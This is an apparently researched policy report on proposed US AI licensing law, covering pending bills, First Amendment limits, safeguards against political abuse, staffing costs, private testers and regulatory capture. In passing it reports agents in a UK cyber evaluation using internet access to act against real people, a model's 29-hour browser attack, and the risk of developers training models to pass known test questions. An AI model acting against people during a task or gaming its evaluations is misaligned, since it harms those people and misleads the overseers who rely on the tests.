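Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that senators were negotiating, which would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. Senator John Kennedy's bill for a "kill switch" to shut models down had no timetable, and neither did the Sanders ban, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

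Bills that haven't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins, so Schiff and the others will almost certainly have to introduce theirs again. Democrats will then have the majority, and even the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, has asked the new Congress to set safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). But Trump can veto a bill, and his own order disclaims licensing. The three December bills have only one Republican sponsor among them, on the SAFE AI Act.

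However, sponsors have quickly changed what they are willing to propose. A leading House draft in June would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws, so a state could go further than Congress. California has already proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories. Bills from both parties now include an emergency power to block models, so that power seems considerably more likely to pass than a requirement that every model be approved.

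### Is approval a restraint on speech?

Opponents could challenge a licensing law under the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which block speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that had let judges shut down a scandalous newspaper. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Opponents could argue that people use language models to read and write, so an official who decides which models they may use has some control over what they can say.

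The nearest case also concerned export controls on software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. It reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the rules let officials block publication indefinitely without clear criteria. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they decided. The ruling is therefore not binding, but a company in Anthropic's position could make a similar complaint about missing criteria and deadlines.

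It is uncertain whether courts would treat an AI model like Bernstein's program. People can understand source code by reading it, but not the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not the ideas in it. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

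Supporters of licensing can build on the DVD case. A regulator who checks whether a model can break into a browser tests what the model does, not what opinions it expresses. The July FRONTIER Act is partly consistent with this distinction, since it excludes information that people can already find elsewhere. An American court would strike down tests like China's for violations of "socialist core values". Some dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, are harder to classify because the help consists of words. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material.

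If courts did treat a model's release as protected speech, licensing would have to work very differently. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed a licensing scheme only if the censor had to approve the film or go to court within a short fixed time, and had to prove there that the film was unprotected. Under the same rules for AI, a developer could release a model if the government missed its deadline, and the government would have to prove the model was dangerous to block it. This would remove the main advantage of a licence, and the result would resemble Anthropic's draft.

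Courts are less strict about licences that don't depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large gatherings in parks without demanding the full set of *Freedman* safeguards, because officials had adequate standards and a court could review their decisions. An AI licensing law limited to severe physical harm, with published criteria, would probably have its best chance under this rule. If it also let the regulator refuse a model for bias or misinformation, it would be much easier to challenge.

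### Political abuse and the safeguards against it

The Cato Institute fears that officials would use the power to block models to punish companies they dislike, and it considers the danger greater for AI than for most products because people use AI to express themselves. An official might never need to refuse a licence, because hinting that the next review could be slow might be enough to make a company change how its chatbot answers questions about the president. Rivals could also abuse the system, since companies will have a strong incentive to report faults in each other's products. The warning about Fable, which may have been entirely correct, came from another company.

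Such abuse doesn't require a licensing law. Cato points out that the administration needs only an existing tool, such as export controls or declaring a company a risk to the government's supply chain. It therefore makes sense to compare formal licensing with the powers officials already have, and a well-written licensing law could be less dangerous than those powers.

Published criteria are the most basic safeguard, because a company can't show that officials treated it unfairly if nobody knows the standard. The July FRONTIER Act would require the regulator to make its rules through the ordinary public procedure, in which anyone can comment on a draft. The tests in the June order are classified, understandably, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass and an attacker could learn from them. But the government could publish the level of ability it considers dangerous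 and keep only the questions secret.

Written reasons make a decision easier to challenge. If the Commerce Department had needed to set out its evidence about Fable, even in a secret document for Anthropic and a judge, it would have had to show that the loophole existed and that suspending every foreign user was proportionate. Anthropic and its competitors would also have learned what to fix.

An agency's reasons carry more weight when a court can review them, and the scope of that review depends on the law the agency uses. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law that normally lets companies challenge federal agencies in court, so Anthropic would have had to rely on narrower arguments, such as constitutional ones. A licensing statute with ordinary judicial review would give a company more protection than Anthropic had in June.

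The SAFE AI Act draft would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to halt models, while most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. This is a weakness because the Secretary could halt models before the standards for judging them applied. The sponsors promise due process and describe the power as limited to models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", but Congress could reduce the risk by making emergency orders expire after, say, 30 days unless a judge extends them.

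None of these safeguards works well when officials favour a company. A company will not appeal if its model is approved too easily, and the people the model might harm may never learn that there was a problem. Independent test reports would help, because there would be a record when an official approved a model against the testers' advice. The public would need to see at least a summary of each report, as Malgieri and Pasquale propose for the justifications in their scheme.

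## What staff, money and access would a licensing authority need?

An authority that licensed only frontier models would need perhaps 150 people and $85 million a year. Its budget would be close to that of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and more than eight times that of its American counterpart, CAISI. If every AI product needed the same review, the authority would need about as many reviewers as the United States has government bank examiners. Money is probably the easiest of its needs to meet. The authority would also need a legal right to see the models, a secure place to test them and enough independence to refuse a licence.

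### The work and the skills it takes

| Task | Who can do it | What they need access to | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests and standards | Test designers, and specialists in fields such as biology | Older models to try the tests on | Moderate |
| Reviewing applications | Engineers, statisticians and lawyers | All test results, with transcripts | Little |
| Repeating tests and running new ones | Red-teamers and software engineers | The model, with and without its safeguards | A lot |
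| Inspecting companies | Security specialists | Premises, logs and staff | Little |
| Monitoring after release | Data analysts and investigators | Incident reports and records of use | Moderate |
| Withdrawing a licence | Lawyers and technical witnesses | Evidence that will stand up in court | Little |

Testing needs a lot of computing power because agents now work for a long time. GPT-6 Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser, with up to 64 sub-agents, could have taken more than 1,800 agent-hours. A failed attempt can use as much computing power as a successful one, and a regulator has to make many attempts before it can learn much from a failure.

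### A rough estimate

Suppose seven developers each release about six models a year, so the authority receives around 40 applications. If six evaluators spend three months on each, the reviews take 40 × 6 × ¼ = 60 staff-years. The other figures in this table are also assumptions.

| Work | Assumption | Staff-years |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing and testing | 40 applications, six people for three months each | 60 |
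| Monitoring and inspection | 80 licensed models in use, a quarter of a person's time each | 20 |
| Writing tests and standards | A permanent team | 20 |
| Security and computing | A permanent team | 20 |
| Lawyers, managers and support | One for every four of the others | 30 |
| Total | | 150 |

If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, staff cost $45 million a year. Computing at $1 million per application adds $40 million, though this is the least certain figure. The total is just over $2 million per application. The FDA charged more than $4 million for a new drug application with clinical data in the 2025 financial year, so frontier developers could easily pay for their own reviews.

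The estimate assumes that applications arrive evenly, with ten under review at any time, but companies tend to release models in response to each other. If 20 applications arrived in the same quarter, the authority would need 120 evaluators instead of 60, or half the applicants would have to wait. Three months is also a long time to review a model that its developer will replace in six. A team of 18 evaluators might finish a review in one month with the same total staff time, but only if they could do most of the work in parallel.

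The scope of the law affects the workload much more than any of this:

| What needs a licence | Applications a year | Review | Staff-years for reviews alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 40 | Six people for three months | 60 |
| Every AI product | 10,000 | Six people for three months | 15,000 |
| Every AI product | 10,000 | Two people for one month | 1,670 |
| The riskiest tenth of products | 1,000 | Two people for one month | 170 |

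The figure of 10,000 is a guess, and it leaves out updates. If each product changed monthly and one update in ten fell outside the product's change plan, the authority would receive another 12,000 applications a year. A law that covered every product would therefore need either thousands of staff or very light reviews, which would repeat the weakness of the FDA's route for AI devices. It seems more sensible to license only the riskiest products, and to have agencies that already know the sector do it.

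### What existing bodies have to work with

| Body | Resources | Work so far | Can it demand to see a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | No |
| UK AISI | About $80 million a year | Dozens of vulnerabilities found before release | No |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Has enforced the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Yes, but mainly once the model is on the market |
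| FDA | About $7 billion a year for all its work, nearly half of it from company fees | 1,614 AI devices on its list | Yes, if the product is a medical device |

The first two budgets come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

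CAISI has run many evaluations for its budget. By its own count, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies could take part. If CAISI had the same budget throughout the two years or so before that date, it spent at most about $500,000 per evaluation, a quarter of the cost in the estimate above. But some of the evaluations may have been quick checks, and none had to support a decision that a company could challenge in court.

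Banking supervision is the usual example of what serious oversight takes. Government agencies in the United States employ around 15,000 bank examiners. Carpenter and Ezell give a figure of over 60,000, but that matches the count for the whole occupation, and most financial examiners work for banks and other private firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Examiners* gives 70,000 jobs in 2025, with 10% in the federal government and 8% in state governments, or about 12,600 government jobs. The Bureau counted another 2,250 at the central bank in 2023. Together these make around 15,000, which is 100 times the staff in the estimate for frontier models, but the United States has thousands of banks and only a handful of frontier developers.

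### Is licensing feasible?

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubted that a government could run a licensing regime for AI. They argued it couldn't hire enough experts, since fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went to work in government. They also expected trouble with standards for general-purpose models and with small or foreign developers. A single AI agency might also duplicate the work of agencies that already oversee medicine or finance.

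There is some evidence that government agencies find even simple tasks hard, such as listing the AI they use. Before the US government began listing its own uses of AI, about 30 Stanford students spent more than a year compiling such a list. When agencies had to publish their own lists, at most half of those with known uses did so, and the border agency at first didn't count its face-scanning system as AI. A licensing authority would face the same arguments about what counts as AI, but with companies that have much more to lose.

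The objection about hiring experts now looks weaker, at least for frontier models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK institute has attracted top technical staff despite paying less than private companies. The institute also found behaviour in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's own test had missed. Evidently, a few dozen good evaluators can learn important things about a model before its release.

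The objection about standards has held up better. Neither CAISI nor the UK institute has had to decide how much risk is too much, because neither can refuse a release. They can report a weakness, but the company decides whether it matters. An authority with a veto would have to set a limit and defend it, and the UK institute's success is little evidence that a licensing authority could do so.

CAISI's recent history also suggests that keeping an agency stable is a problem, which Guha and colleagues mentioned only briefly. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would put the center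 into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). This would make the center harder to abolish, but the government could still neglect it just as easily.

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says in a summary of the paper that an agency and its standards would take "months, if not years to establish." That is a good reason not to have a licence requirement take effect the day it passes, as India discovered, but a weak argument against ever having one.

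### Who should pay private testers?

An authority could reduce its workload by letting private organisations do some of the testing, as the FRONTIER Act proposes. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims currently rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessments by vendors the companies select. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund testers.

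Audits of two companies' hiring software show what can go wrong. As Guha and colleagues describe, HireVue announced that its product had passed a civil rights audit, but people had to sign a confidentiality agreement to read it. Pymetrics advertised its audit as neutral, although it had framed the questions itself. It then helped lobby for a New York City law requiring audits of hiring software.

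The best evidence on how to pay testers comes from pollution control. In a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, factories in one group chose and paid their own environmental auditors, as usual. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors in the second group reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. A licensing authority could copy this by collecting a fee from each applicant, choosing the tester itself and repeating a sample of the tests. The trial changed several things at once, so copying only the payment rule might achieve less.

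Companies can also influence a test before anyone runs it. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, wrote a test of chemistry risks called DualChem through a partnership with the US center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A licensing authority should check the test independently before using it to judge Meta's models, even if it is excellent.

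Someone also has to supervise the testers. In American accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal, supervises the auditors. In 2022 it inspected more than 200 audit firms and reviewed over 800 audits, and it expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits. Guha and colleagues cite research that its inspections have nevertheless improved audits. Delegating tests therefore changes the authority's work more than it removes that work, and the authority still needs staff who could do the tests themselves.

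### The Boeing 737 MAX and the French breast implants

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft makers, who know the aircraft better than any official could, carry out much of its certification work. For decades the arrangement seemed to work well. On the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on, eventually including MCAS, the software that later pushed the noses of two aircraft down until they crashed.

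MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing changed it so that it could move the tail surface about four times as far as in the original design. Key FAA officials didn't know about this change when they approved the aircraft. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, about four in ten respondents who did certification work for the FAA reported possible undue pressure. They were judging their own employer's product while the company was racing to catch up with Airbus.

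In 2020 Congress made the FAA responsible for approving the individual employees who do delegated work, and limited its power to delegate review of new safety-critical features until it has checked the assumptions behind them. An AI authority could follow the same rule and delegate only familiar tests. Private testers could then do most of the testing for a product like a cancer detector. The authority could delegate much less for frontier models, because so much about each new model is unfamiliar. It should also review any feature that changes after a delegated review, because the FAA lost track of MCAS after such a change.

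Europe has had a similar problem even with outside assessors. In 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that the company paid, had certified its quality system for years. The assessors checked procedures instead of testing implants, and they announced their visits, so the company's staff had time to hide the silicone.

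The EU responded with unannounced visits and made every notified body for medical devices qualify again. Many took years or gave up. The queues grew, and the EU had to extend its deadlines for older devices. The same could happen with AI if a law set high standards for testers before enough testers could meet them.

### Who could capture the authority?

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. AEI, a free-market think tank, says economists were less surprised than most when Sam Altman asked for licensing in 2023, because the costs of approval burden start-ups more than OpenAI. But Altman later opposed licensing, which makes it less likely that he saw it mainly as protection from competitors.

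An authority is easier to capture if it depends on the companies it regulates. The UK institute can't compel developers to share their models, so it relies on their goodwill for access. If a harsh report might lead a developer to withhold its next model, the institute has a reason to be tactful. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A legal right of access would remove this pressure at almost no cost.

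Fees can make an authority depend on industry in a less obvious way. A company pays the FDA when it applies, whatever the agency decides, so the fee doesn't directly reward approval. But the agency negotiates its review deadlines with industry every five years, when Congress renews the fees. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before these deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. An AI authority could charge fees but leave the deadlines to Congress.

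Pay matters because evaluators who expect to work for an applicant next year may not want to annoy it. No government will match what frontier developers pay their best researchers, but public pay doesn't have to be low. Federal financial examiners earned a median of $151,360 in 2025, compared with $80,240 for those at lenders, although the federal staff may be more senior. The main federal bank regulators don't rely on annual funding from Congress and can pay more than the ordinary civil service. An AI authority with the same freedom could probably keep many good evaluators, especially if a waiting period stopped them from moving straight to an applicant.

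Politicians can capture an agency too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring the center more prominence and money, and both groups could be right. The arrangement is worrying for a body that only gives advice and would be much worse for one that could block a product. The law would need to protect the head of a licensing authority from dismissal without cause, as far as the courts allow.

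### Testing dangerous models safely

An authority that held copies of every new frontier model, some without safeguards, would be an attractive target for spies. It could avoid this by testing on the developer's computers, but the developer might then see the test questions and train its next model on them. A third option is a secure facility that neither side fully controls. CAISI's agreements already allow testing in classified settings. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform at CAISI's parent institute that grades models on data it doesn't share. Keeping the data private addresses the problem of leaked questions.

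The authority's own tests could also hurt people. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Companies could release their models during the pause, but under a licensing law they would have had to wait. With 40 applications a year, a two-month pause would delay about seven, so the authority would need a second test site or an agreement to use another country's.

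### Can AI review AI?

AI could save the authority a lot of time. It can read thousands of transcripts, rerun an applicant's tests and compare a safety case with earlier ones to look for missing hazards. If it halved the evaluators' work, the 60 staff-years would fall to 30. But applicants might use the same tools to write applications twice as long, which could cancel the saving.

The authority would first have to measure how many faults the AI misses. It could hide known faults in old applications and count how many the AI finds. For new applications, people could read 300 randomly chosen transcripts that the AI had passed. If they found no serious faults, they could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of the passed transcripts had one.

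If the authority uses an AI model to help review applications, that model shouldn't come from the applicant, since it might have the same weaknesses as the model under review. A rival's model would create a conflict of interest, and the authority would have to send confidential files to the rival unless it could run the model itself. An open-weight model on the authority's own computers avoids both problems, but it may be less capable than the model it reviews. Whichever model the authority uses, people should make the final decision, because a company that loses hundreds of millions of dollars over a refused licence will want to question whoever refused it.

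### What takes a year and what takes decades

A government could build several of these capacities within a year. One short clause in a law can give evaluators the right to see a model, and another can set a fee. An authority that took over the staff of an existing institute could start testing almost at once. It could also begin with a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial like Utah's. Guha and colleagues recommend sandboxes so that officials and companies can learn before licensing begins.

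Skilled reviewers would take time to train. New financial examiners usually train on the job for more than a year, even though their field has settled rules. Experience alone doesn't make reviewers consistent. In one study of health inspections, inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation. More training and review by colleagues improved their consistency in a randomised trial. The AI authority could sometimes have two teams review the same application. Doing this for one in ten applications would add only six staff-years.

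Standards, professions and regulators can take decades to develop. The United States had a standard for electronic fingerprint scans in 1993 but didn't collect all ten prints at every visa office and airport until 2008. Accountants took several decades to begin to professionalise, and their self-regulation still failed to prevent Enron. The FDA couldn't demand proof that a drug works until 56 years after the first federal drug law, and it began charging application fees 30 years later.

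An AI authority could copy much of what these institutions learned about inspections, fees and conflicts of interest, but it would have to learn for itself which test results predict harm. The FDA learned this for drugs by following thousands of them after their release. An AI authority would have to keep every application, including the ones it refused, and compare the test results with what each product later did.
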